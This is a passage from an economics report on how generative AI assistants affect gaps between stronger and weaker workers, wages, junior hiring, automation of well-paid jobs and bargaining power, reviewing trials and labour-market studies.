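Support workers are also in an unusually good position to learn, because they see the same kinds of problem every day and find out within minutes how a customer reacts to a suggestion. A tenant who disputes one deposit in ten years gets no such practice. An assistant may only help one-time claimants like this write a better letter, but that may be enough.

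Whether an AI tool improves workers' skills or only their output affects their bargaining power. A support worker who has learned to ask better questions can take that skill to another employer, while one who does well only with the tool may be no more attractive to an employer that doesn't have it.

### What the tasks have in common

Weaker workers caught up on tasks the AI could already do well. At BCG, the researchers checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful work on the shoe tasks from simple instructions. When they gave other consultants a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4, those with AI did worse than those without. The GPT-3 support tool made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, so it had fewer chances to mislead novices.

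The tasks were also well defined. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that a short prompt could fully describe their writing tasks, which required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. In a later survey, some of their participants said ChatGPT wasn't useful in their actual jobs, mostly because it lacked enough information about their customers or products. Cruces and colleagues likewise gave participants everything they needed in the email and the report.

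Perhaps most importantly, a weak user could copy the AI's answer unchanged. In the Argentine trial, 64% of the replies from people who used the assistant included a full copy of text it had written. Someone who can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one will still do well by copying a good one. But copying is harmful when the AI's answer is wrong, because the people who benefit most from copying are often the least able to spot the mistake.

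Researchers have tested tasks like these much more often than harder ones. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the experiments and rated each task on how much knowledge it needs, how clear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another and how much context it requires. They call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of the four. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, where novices tended to gain most. Results on complex tasks were mixed. Counting published studies will therefore make AI look more equalizing than it is across all work.

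The gap between weaker and stronger workers also narrowed in real customer service work, so the effect isn't just a product of artificial tasks. But those workers dealt with recurring problems, and the companies had built tools specifically for them.

Usually only some parts of a dispute with an institution fit these conditions. Turning a patient's notes into a clear appeal letter fits them well, and patients who write badly should gain more from this help than those who write well. Working out which missing record led the insurer to refuse the claim is harder, because the answer may depend on facts the patient doesn't know are relevant. Newer models can do many more tasks than GPT-3 or GPT-4 could, so weaker users should be able to catch up on more tasks. But even a very good model may give the wrong advice if the patient leaves out a crucial fact.

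## When does AI help stronger users pull ahead?

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten recent experiments that compared how much AI helped stronger and weaker workers. The gap between the two groups narrowed in seven, including studies of customer support, writing, consulting and coding. It widened in three, which covered small businesses, debating and investment analysis. In all three, people had to do something with the AI's answer before anyone measured the result. An entrepreneur had to act on the advice, a debater had to speak, and an investor had to work out what a summary implied about next year's earnings.

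### Choosing which advice to follow

Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya who ran small businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. A random half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp, while the other half got standard training guides from the International Labour Organization. For about two and a half months, the researchers asked everyone about revenue and profits.

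*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* compared business owners given an AI assistant with owners given guides, and found no clear effect on the average business. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners with the guides. Owners who were already doing well may have done over 15% better with the assistant.

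The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers, David Holtz, works, struggling owners more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Successful owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their business.

Generic advice to cut prices could hurt a business. A shop that buys shirts for $8 and sells 100 a month at $10 makes a profit of $200. If it cuts the price to $9, it has to sell 200 shirts to make the same profit. An owner who knows that customers won't buy twice as many will ignore the advice, but one who doesn't may earn less by following it.

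This explanation is less certain than the result. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but they dropped that explanation from the published paper. The trial compared the assistant with training guides, which may have helped struggling owners, so it doesn't show that those owners would have been better off with no help.

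Still, many people with a dispute are in a similar position to the struggling owners. An assistant might tell a tenant with a broken boiler that some tenants withhold rent until the landlord fixes it. Withholding rent is lawful in some places and grounds for eviction in others, so the tenant has to find out which applies before acting.

### When nobody can paste the answer

Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, ran a debating competition for 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in spring 2023. Everyone debated the first round without AI. A random half then got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and used it to prepare for the later rounds. The others prepared with the ordinary internet. Each student argued one side of a policy question, such as whether the state should set rents, with three minutes to open and two to reply. Three experienced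 debaters or debating teachers, unaware of the experiment, scored each recording out of 50.

Average scores were 2.2% higher with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students on merit scholarships, scores were 11.8% higher (33.8 points versus 30.2), compared with 1.5% among everyone else. The scholarship result is based on only about 21 students, but the pattern is somewhat more believable because students who had scored in the top half of the first round also did better with ChatGPT, while those in the bottom half didn't.

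The judges' marks for different parts of the debate suggest why. Scholarship students improved in four of the five categories, including the credibility of their evidence and their replies to the other side. Students without scholarships improved only in the clarity of their position, and the credibility of their evidence fell slightly, though that drop may also be due to chance. A student could take a clear structure from ChatGPT, but had to judge which of its facts to trust and answer an opponent without its help. A tenant at a hearing or a worker in a pay meeting has to do much the same.

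Roldán-Monés also randomly assigned which side students had to defend. ChatGPT added 1.7 points for students defending the position with strong support in economics, but nothing for those defending the one with weak support. If that holds in other disputes, assistants will help people with good claims more than people with bad ones. Students with ChatGPT also seemed more likely to beat an opponent who didn't have it, but had no advantage over one who did. These last estimates are imprecise, but they are what one would expect when two sides compete directly.

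The gap widened in a milder way in the investment experiment by Kim and colleagues. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* reports that participants read material from earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results. Some read the raw transcript, and others read a GPT-4o summary written either for beginners or for people with some financial training. Participants then predicted whether earnings would rise and divided an imaginary $1,000 among two companies' shares and cash.

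Summaries that matched the reader's level improved earnings forecasts by 18% for sophisticated investors and by 7% for unsophisticated ones. Both groups gained, unlike in Kenya. The researchers had prepared the summaries in advance, so poor prompting can't explain the difference. The sophisticated investors may have better understood what the information meant for future earnings, or the simpler summaries may have left out useful detail.

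Outside the laboratory, people also choose what to use AI for. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 people who invest their own money, nearly half of whom already used generative AI for investing. The more sophisticated investors better understood what AI was good at and made more use of those strengths.

### A convincing wrong answer

In the BCG experiment, 373 consultants were given a problem that the researchers had chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Even when given all the material and the instructions, GPT-4 would typically pick the wrong brand.

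*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand without AI, 70.6% did with GPT-4, and 60% did with GPT-4 and a guide to writing good prompts. The difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant, so the guide may not have done any harm, but it clearly didn't teach people when to distrust the model. Compared with consultants without AI, those with GPT-4 alone spent 18% less time on the problem, and those who also had the guide spent 30% less.

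Graders who didn't know the right answer then rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. They gave an average of 5.9 out of 10 to consultants without AI, 6.9 to those with GPT-4 and 7.3 to those who also had the guide. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI got higher ratings.

We can't tell from these averages whether AI misled weaker consultants more often than stronger ones. BCG hires very selectively, so the experiment mainly shows that capable people can still fall for a plausible mistake. Knowledge of the particular problem should help more than general ability. An insurer's reviewer who reads the same policy every day will notice when an appeal relies on a clause that doesn't apply, while the patient who sent it may think the appeal is excellent.

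### Is using AI well a separate skill?

People who get bad results from AI may know too little about the problem, or they may be bad at using the tool. A few hours of practice might fix poor tool use, but learning a subject such as insurance law takes much longer.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) studied 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students had to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. One randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, videos, classmates or anything else except a language model.

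The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. Students with better grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with worse ones, and Anand and Idan found no clear sign that prior knowledge of the subject mattered either. The students who gained most had what they call AI interaction competence, which means asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining the request when an answer isn't good enough. Beginners with this skill gained a lot, much more than beginners without it.

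There are several reasons to be cautious about this. Anand and Idan write in one place that students assessed their own competence with AI and in another that the researchers inferred it from behaviour, so it isn't clear what they measured. The competence scores also had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on the first exam, so the skill wasn't independent of knowledge. The students were using ChatGPT to learn about language models, a subject in which people who are good with ChatGPT may have a head start. Finally, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it, which makes the comparison of averages less reliable.

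Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also got a roadmap listing the important topics and a sensible order for studying them. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and their scores varied less. Students with little skill in using AI seemed to benefit most from the roadmap. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The roadmap results are only weakly significant, but the idea is easy to try. A tenants' union could give every member a roadmap for deposit disputes that covers which documents to find, which deadlines to check and what to ask the assistant at each step.

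### Expertise and coding agents

Most of these trials used models that are now old. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers more recent ones. It analyses about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. They used Claude Code, an agent that writes, runs and repairs software on a person's instructions.

A Claude model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precise their directions were, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent more than it corrected them. Someone could be rated an expert without being a programmer. An accountant who had never used Python would qualify by specifying exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and noticing the case it got wrong.

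The model also judged whether people had achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests or a person confirming that the work was right. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level and above. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, on the same subject and of similar value, so the difference isn't just due to experts choosing easier tasks.

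The relative gap between experts and novices was larger in sessions that ran into trouble, where experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices may also have been stuck on easier problems, since the average value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top.

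Being a professional programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of software engineers, and managers did slightly better than the engineers.

In these cases, people got more from the tool because they already understood the problem. But most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and experts did only a little better than people with a working grasp of the subject. This is fairly good news for someone in a dispute. A patient, for example, may be able to learn enough about one denied claim to direct an assistant well, without knowing as much about insurance as the insurer does.

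*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a smaller study at IG Group, an online trading company, that found a similar pattern. In the study, 78 employees used AI to plan and write investing articles for the company's website, which was normally the web analysts' job. Marketing staff's finished articles averaged 3.92 out of 5, almost the same as the analysts' 3.96, while those by software developers and other technical staff averaged 3.42. All three groups planned the articles about equally well. The study included only 12 analysts, so the averages are rough, but AI seems to have made up for a small lack of relevant experience and not for a large one.

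Anthropic's study has more serious limits. The company was studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in showing that people who can't program can use it. One of its models rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings may partly measure the same thing. If a session goes badly and the agent keeps correcting the user, the user will look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone used the finished code or whether it was worth anything.

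The study's most important limitation for the question of inequality is that it had no comparison group working without Claude Code. Experts succeeded about 18 percentage points more often than novices with the agent, but they would also outperform novices without it. If experts would have succeeded 25% of the time on their own and novices 1%, the agent narrowed the gap from 24 points to 18. If experts would have succeeded only 5% of the time and novices still 1%, it widened the gap from four points to 18. The study shows that expertise still helps people who have an agent, but not whether agents have made it a bigger advantage.

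### How one tool can narrow a gap and then widen it

Benzell and Myers also built a simple model that can produce both results. A job consists of two tasks, and a worker's output Y depends on their skill at each:

Y = √(task 1 × task 2)

Because the two skills are multiplied, doing either task badly limits the whole result. An AI tool can do one of the tasks, and a worker hands that task over only if the tool does it better than they do.

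Suppose a strong worker has skills of 4 and 8, and a weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. The strong worker produces √32, or 5.66, and the weak worker produces √2, or 1.41. A tool then becomes available that does task 1 and improves over time.

| Tool's level at task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
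| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

Until the tool reaches level 4, only the weak worker gains from it, so the gap shrinks. Beyond level 4, both workers use it and are equally good at task 1, but the strong worker is still four times as good at task 2. Each further improvement raises both outputs by the same percentage, which adds more to the larger one. At level 9 the gap is back to its original size, and at level 16 it is a third larger than without the tool.

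But the ratio of the strong worker's output to the weak worker's falls from 4 to 2 and stays there no matter how good the tool becomes. Whether the weak worker has lost ground therefore depends on how output turns into money or power. If each unit of output earns a dollar, the difference in their incomes shrinks and then grows. But if the two compete directly and each gets a share in proportion to output, the weak worker's share rises from 20% to 33% and stays there.

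The same reasoning can apply to a patient and an insurer. Suppose task 1 is writing a persuasive argument and task 2 is finding out how similar claims were decided, which the insurer can do from its own records. An excellent writing tool would make the two sides equal at task 1 but leave the insurer's full advantage at task 2.

So far the strong worker has been better at both tasks. Suppose instead that the strong worker has skills of 4 and 1, and the weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. Their outputs are 2 and 1.41, a gap of 0.59. If a tool can now do task 2 at level 2, the weak worker gains nothing, but the strong worker's skill at that task doubles. The strong worker's output rises to 2.83 and the gap grows to 1.41. Similarly, a lawyer who is excellent in court but bad at paperwork might gain more from a drafting tool than a colleague who already drafts well.

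A tool for task 1 would have the opposite effect, because the weak worker needs more help there. At level 2 it would make the two workers equal, and at level 4 the worker who started out weaker would be ahead, by 2.83 to 2. This reversal could go unnoticed in a study that measured only the size of the gap.

Whether a tool narrows the gap at first thus depends partly on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Benzell and Myers looked at the maths and verbal scores of 1,618 American workers on the SAT, a university entrance test, and found a correlation of 0.61, which was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. They suggest this may be why most trials so far have found that AI narrows the gap. The tools did mental work better than the weakest workers but not than the best, and the weakest workers tended to be weak at most of it.

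Within a single firm, the correlation between skills at different tasks could be negative. If a firm hires people of about the same overall ability, those who are better at one task must be worse at another. A tool may therefore widen gaps in a trial at one company even if it would narrow them across the whole workforce.

The model also assumes that workers know when the tool is better than they are, but the consultants at BCG often didn't. If the weak worker in the first example hands task 2 to a tool that does it at level 1, output falls from 1.41 to 1. A worker who makes this mistake will fall further behind a stronger colleague who avoids it, regardless of how their skills are correlated.

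### Will better models need less from their users?

In many of the cases Benzell and Myers examine, the gap between two workers narrows and later widens as a tool improves. But if AI becomes better than both at every task, they hand over everything and produce the same output. In practice, that would require AI to take over the user's judgment too, including deciding what to ask, which facts matter and whether to believe the answer.

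Better models should at least reduce the need to catch mistakes. The three trials that found a widening gap between stronger and weaker users tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and a current model would very probably choose the right brand in the BCG problem.

The Claude Code data are mixed on this. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and success rates rose both inside and outside software jobs. But the five-point gap between those groups did not change. People still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The estimated value of the average session also rose by 27%, which suggests that people attempted more ambitious work as the agents improved. If that continues, they may still need about as much judgment as before, but for harder problems.

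Unlike a programmer's work, a dispute doesn't necessarily get harder as the assistant gets better. A tenant trying to recover a deposit, for example, will have the same claim next year. Better models could therefore reduce the advantage of expertise faster for one-time claimants than for programmers, unless the other side makes the dispute more complicated in response.

Much also depends on whether assistants learn to ask for the information they need. In the Argentine trial, the researchers had already given the assistant all the relevant facts. An assistant for Kenyan shop owners could ask about profit margins before suggesting a price cut. Holtz thinks the assistant in the Kenyan trial is only "a few tweaks away" from helping most people, and points to some evidence that human coaches can supply the missing judgment. After development, the assistant cost only a few dollars per person,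 so even a little coaching might become the main expense.

Anthropic suggests tracking whether expertise gives users less of an advantage over time, which would suggest that models are starting to supply the judgment users now bring. Repeating the Kenyan trial with a current model would be a stronger test, because it would measure profits and include owners without the assistant.

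## Do workers or employers keep the gains?

An AI assistant that makes a worker more productive leaves more money for the worker and the employer to divide, but it can also change how easily each could do without the other.

### Why pay can fall when output rises

Suppose an experienced support worker produces $60,000 of value a year. A novice would produce $40,000 and accept $30,000, leaving the employer with $10,000. The employer would pay the experienced worker up to $50,000, because above that hiring the novice is more profitable. If the experienced worker could earn $36,000 elsewhere and the two sides settle halfway between that and $50,000, the wage is $43,000.

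If an AI assistant raises the experienced worker's output to $62,000 and would raise the novice's to $52,000, the employer would now keep $22,000 by hiring the novice. The most the employer should pay the experienced worker therefore falls to $40,000, and splitting the difference gives a wage of $38,000. The experienced worker produces $2,000 more than before but earns $5,000 less, even though the worker's outside option hasn't changed.

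However, other employers may also want productive novices. If competition raises a novice's pay to $38,000, hiring one leaves the employer with $14,000, and the experienced worker's pay recovers to $42,000. The novice then receives most of the gain from their extra output. How much employers keep therefore depends largely on how hard they compete for novices.

### Which tasks the tool takes over

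David Autor, an economist at MIT, argues that AI could let more people do expert work by giving them access to knowledge that is now scarce. For example, a legal assistant might handle simple cases that currently need a lawyer. That would give the legal assistant better job options elsewhere, but lawyers would face more competition.

Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that a technology's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes from a job. Suppose a claims handler spends half the day entering data and half judging disputed claims. If software takes over the data entry, the firm may need fewer handlers, but pay can rise for those who remain because few people can do the judging. If software takes over the judging instead, many more people can do the remaining work, so pay is likely to fall. Employment can also grow in this second case, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, because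 more people qualify for the job.

### What has happened to pay

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The workers were in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect early, including accounting, teaching and software development. The paper links their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compares how chatbot users and non-users fared after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

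Users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, chatbots had not measurably changed users' earnings or hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

This might simply mean that chatbots weren't yet very useful. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put average time savings at 3%, so even if workers had received half the benefit, the effect on pay would have been too small to detect. But pay hadn't risen even for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, which is more than 12% of an eight-hour day. Most users (85%) said they spent at least some of the saved time on other work tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. If those reports are right, employers got most of the saved time, though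 it's unclear how much it was worth to them.

Some chatbot users earned more after changing occupation. Users were more likely than non-users to have switched since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and office work, which don't require formal credentials. Switchers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. This fits Autor's argument, but people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, and ambitious workers may be more likely both to switch and to try new tools. There were also too few switchers to affect the average.

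American evidence on pay is less consistent. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations where people used AI heavily, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among low earners. They conclude that employers are keeping the gains by holding down pay.

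*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a large study of payroll records, found fewer jobs for young workers and somewhat slower growth in real base pay for people who stayed in jobs exposed to AI. Base pay excludes tips, bonuses and commissions, so the study could miss part of a fall in total pay. Still, the difference in base pay was small and Danish earnings were flat, so it seems too early to conclude that AI has cut wages.

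Workers' share of American income was at a record low in September 2026, but this is weak evidence about AI's effects. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent productivity gains to changes that came before AI.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The payroll study covers 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson worked on both this study and the customer support study. For the payroll study, he and his co-authors ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

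The data show no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample has risen by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

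Employers mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people, and young workers already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. A young worker can therefore keep the same job and salary but lose bargaining power, because there are fewer other jobs to move to.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the online résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as having adopted AI if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior and senior staff at the same firm face the same overall business conditions, so comparing them helps separate the effect of AI from a general slump at the firm.

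Six quarters after the surge in AI adoption began in 2023, junior employment at these firms had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Most of the fall again came from less hiring. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the firms' advertisements for junior jobs. Tasks that senior staff used to do did not noticeably move into those advertisements, although one would expect them to if AI were letting beginners take on expert work.

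### Is AI the cause?

Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and long before the tools could do most junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work later. If so, junior employment may partly recover where those expectations prove wrong, though models have improved a lot since 2023.

Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires, since it makes new staff harder to supervise and train. It spread through many of the same occupations as AI, such as software development and consulting. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall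 of about five percentage points in the junior share, relative to low exposure. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and couldn't. In their payroll records, young workers lost ground in occupations exposed to AI even where the work can't be done from home. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them rather than working alongside it. Remote work doesn't obviously predict that pattern.

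But the payroll study has problems of its own. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to nine. That adjustment may go too far, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The sample also includes only firms that existed throughout the period, most of them fairly large. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data, but the equivalent gap in a national census survey was 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

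In Denmark, young workers also lost ground in occupations exposed to AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms encouraging chatbot use hadn't cut junior jobs more than other firms. This seems to conflict with the American study of individual firms. One possible reason is that encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before capable agents were widely available.

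More recent data haven't settled the question. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and some evidence of a link with remote work. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear effect of AI on employment in October. AI has probably reduced junior hiring at some American firms, but the 19% shortfall probably overstates AI's effect nationally.

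### What trials with a fixed task leave out

AI helps beginners most in trials, yet beginners lose jobs in the payroll data. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger argues that the trials were not designed to measure inequality in the wider economy, because they give everyone the same task.

In real workplaces, people do different tasks. A junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner advises clients, and AI is better at the drafting. A trial that asked both to write a memo might find that the junior gained more, but it would miss the possibility that the firm no longer needs the junior to write memos. It would also miss differences between occupations. If AI greatly raises the output of well-paid office workers and does little for cleaners or carers, the gap between those occupations could widen even as the gaps within each one narrow.

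Trials also hold employment fixed, since researchers give people a tool and measure what they do with it. Suppose ten junior lawyers write 100 memos a month, and an assistant doubles how many each can write. A trial would show that all ten had become twice as productive. But if the firm still needs only 100 memos, it can employ just five of them. It would keep all ten only if clients wanted 200 memos, which could happen if memos became much cheaper.

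Lichtinger accepts the trials' results but disputes the conclusions people draw from them. He also describes a way AI could reduce inequality that trials would miss. If AI lowers the expertise needed to enter a well-paid occupation, more people can compete for its jobs, which narrows the pay gap with other occupations. In his work with Hosseini, predicted productivity gains tend to widen pay differences, while the predicted fall in entry barriers narrows them. It is not yet known which effect is larger.

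The objection is weaker for the disputes covered elsewhere in this report. A tenant seeking the return of a deposit has to make the claim no matter what AI can do, and can't be replaced in that role the way an employee can be laid off.

### Automating jobs that pay a premium

Employers choose which jobs to automate, and they have the most reason to automate the expensive ones. A job can be expensive because it needs rare skill, or because a union, a licensing rule or the employer's own pay policy keeps wages above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call that extra pay a rent.

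Suppose a job pays $27 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine could do the job for $24. The employer saves $3 an hour by automating, but the worker loses $7. The economy is $4 an hour worse off, because a machine costing $24 frees up labour worth $20. If the job had paid $20, the employer would have kept the worker.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, found evidence that this happened often in the US between 1980 and 2016. They compared about 500 groups of workers, defined by education, age, sex and ethnic background, and measured how much of each group's work firms had automated. Within the affected groups, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect workers to earn a premium. Workers in these groups also moved out of industries and occupations that paid more than similar workers earned elsewhere. On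 average, the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives.

They estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups over the period, and that the loss of premiums explains about a fifth of that share. Automating the wrong jobs also cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told MIT News (Dizikes, 2026).

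These figures cover industrial robots and earlier business software, not language models. They also depend on the assumption that premiums stay fixed when technology changes. If workers can take a pay cut to keep their jobs, less of the automation will be wasteful, though they still lose money.

To show the same thing for AI, researchers would need to identify which jobs paid a premium before firms adopted it. They could then test whether firms cut those jobs more than others that AI could do equally well, and whether the displaced workers ended up in worse-paid work. The evidence so far doesn't fit this pattern well. In the American data, the losses fall on people in their early twenties, while experienced workers, who seem more likely to earn a premium, have mostly kept their jobs. But an entry-level programming job may pay far more than a 23-year-old could earn elsewhere, so the young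 workers losing jobs may also have been earning a premium.

### Who owns the best workers' know-how?

The tool in the customer support study learned from the company's best workers. A worker who knows how to calm an angry customer or find an obscure fault can normally threaten to take that knowledge to a competitor. Once the employer's assistant has learned the same methods, the employer keeps much of that knowledge even if the worker leaves.

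American employers generally own what their staff write as part of their jobs, including chat transcripts, so the best workers have no automatic claim to the value of an assistant trained on their chats. If one worker's methods raise the output of 100 colleagues by $2,000 a year each, the employer gains $200,000 a year in output and may pay that worker nothing extra. Workers can still use their general skills elsewhere.

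Employers have some reason to share this money, because workers who expect to train their own replacements may keep their best methods to themselves. A bonus for staff whose work improves the assistant would help, but it is hard to tell whose chats improved it. A payment to the whole team would avoid that problem, although it would reward the best workers less.

### Cheap monitoring

A supervisor in a call centre can listen to a few calls a week, whereas an AI system can check all of them. Managers who can't easily see how hard people work may pay a premium so that staff have something to lose if they are caught slacking. Acemoglu and Restrepo list this as one source of the premiums they study. AI monitoring could therefore reduce pay even if it replaced nobody, because managers would have less reason to pay the premium.

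Let o be what a worker could earn elsewhere, e the value to the worker of taking it easy, and p the chance of being caught and fired. The worker has no reason to slack if the wage w satisfies

w ≥ o + e / p

Suppose a worker could earn $3,000 a month elsewhere and values taking it easy at $100 a month. If the chance of getting caught and fired is 10%, the employer has to pay $4,000 to keep the worker from slacking. If AI monitoring raises that chance to 50%, $3,200 is enough, so the worker does the same work for $800 less.

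This is only a prediction from theory, and monitoring could also help some workers. If employers avoid hiring beginners partly because remote staff are hard to supervise, as Lambert and Schindler believe, easier supervision could make employers more willing to hire them. Workers could also use records of their good work to argue for a raise, if they can see those records.

### Bargaining over AI itself

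The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that policy choices that weakened workers' bargaining position have held down pay, and that technology has had little to do with it. The institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions, therefore sees restoring workers' bargaining power as the best AI policy. Its claim about technology is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation caused about half the rise in inequality between groups. But the two explanations overlap, because automation does less harm to workers who have a say in how employers use it.

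A union that bargains only over pay may give the employer more reason to automate. In the example of the $27 job, the union could do better by also bargaining over whether the employer uses the machine. If they agreed on a wage of $23.50 an hour, the employer would pay less than the machine costs, and the worker would earn $3.50 an hour more than elsewhere.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios limited how the studios could use AI. They could not require writers to use it or use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. These terms protected writers' jobs and pay, but didn't give writers a share of any money the studios saved with AI. Few workers could negotiate even these terms individually, because an employer can replace one worker who refuses to use AI much more easily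 than it can replace all of them.

### Leaving to work independently

Workers might also keep more of the gains by working for themselves. Suppose a designer earns $50,000 at an agency. Working independently, the designer could bill clients $70,000 but would lose $25,000 to bookkeeping, contracts and finding work, leaving $45,000. If an AI assistant cuts those costs to $12,500, going independent brings in $57,500. The agency then has to offer a raise to keep the designer, so the assistant can increase the designer's pay even if they stay.

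Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that applications to start new businesses in the US are well above their pre-pandemic level. Their payroll sample includes few very small firms, so some of the missing junior jobs may have moved to businesses outside it. However, the rise began before ChatGPT's release, and they cite early evidence that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. Self-employment therefore looks more promising for experienced workers with contacts than for beginners who can't find a first job.

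The designer's clients can also use AI, and some will decide they no longer need one. In online freelance markets, demand for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, according to the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed. Demand for AI-related work grew, but demand for novices fell even in some kinds of work that AI complements.

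## What happens when applicants and employers both use AI in hiring?

An employer has to pick a worker out of a pile of applications before the two can bargain over pay. AI can now write most of those applications, and it can also read them. An applicant who has an assistant when others don't has an advantage, but once everyone has one, that advantage may disappear and employers may stop believing what they read.

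### When one applicant gets help

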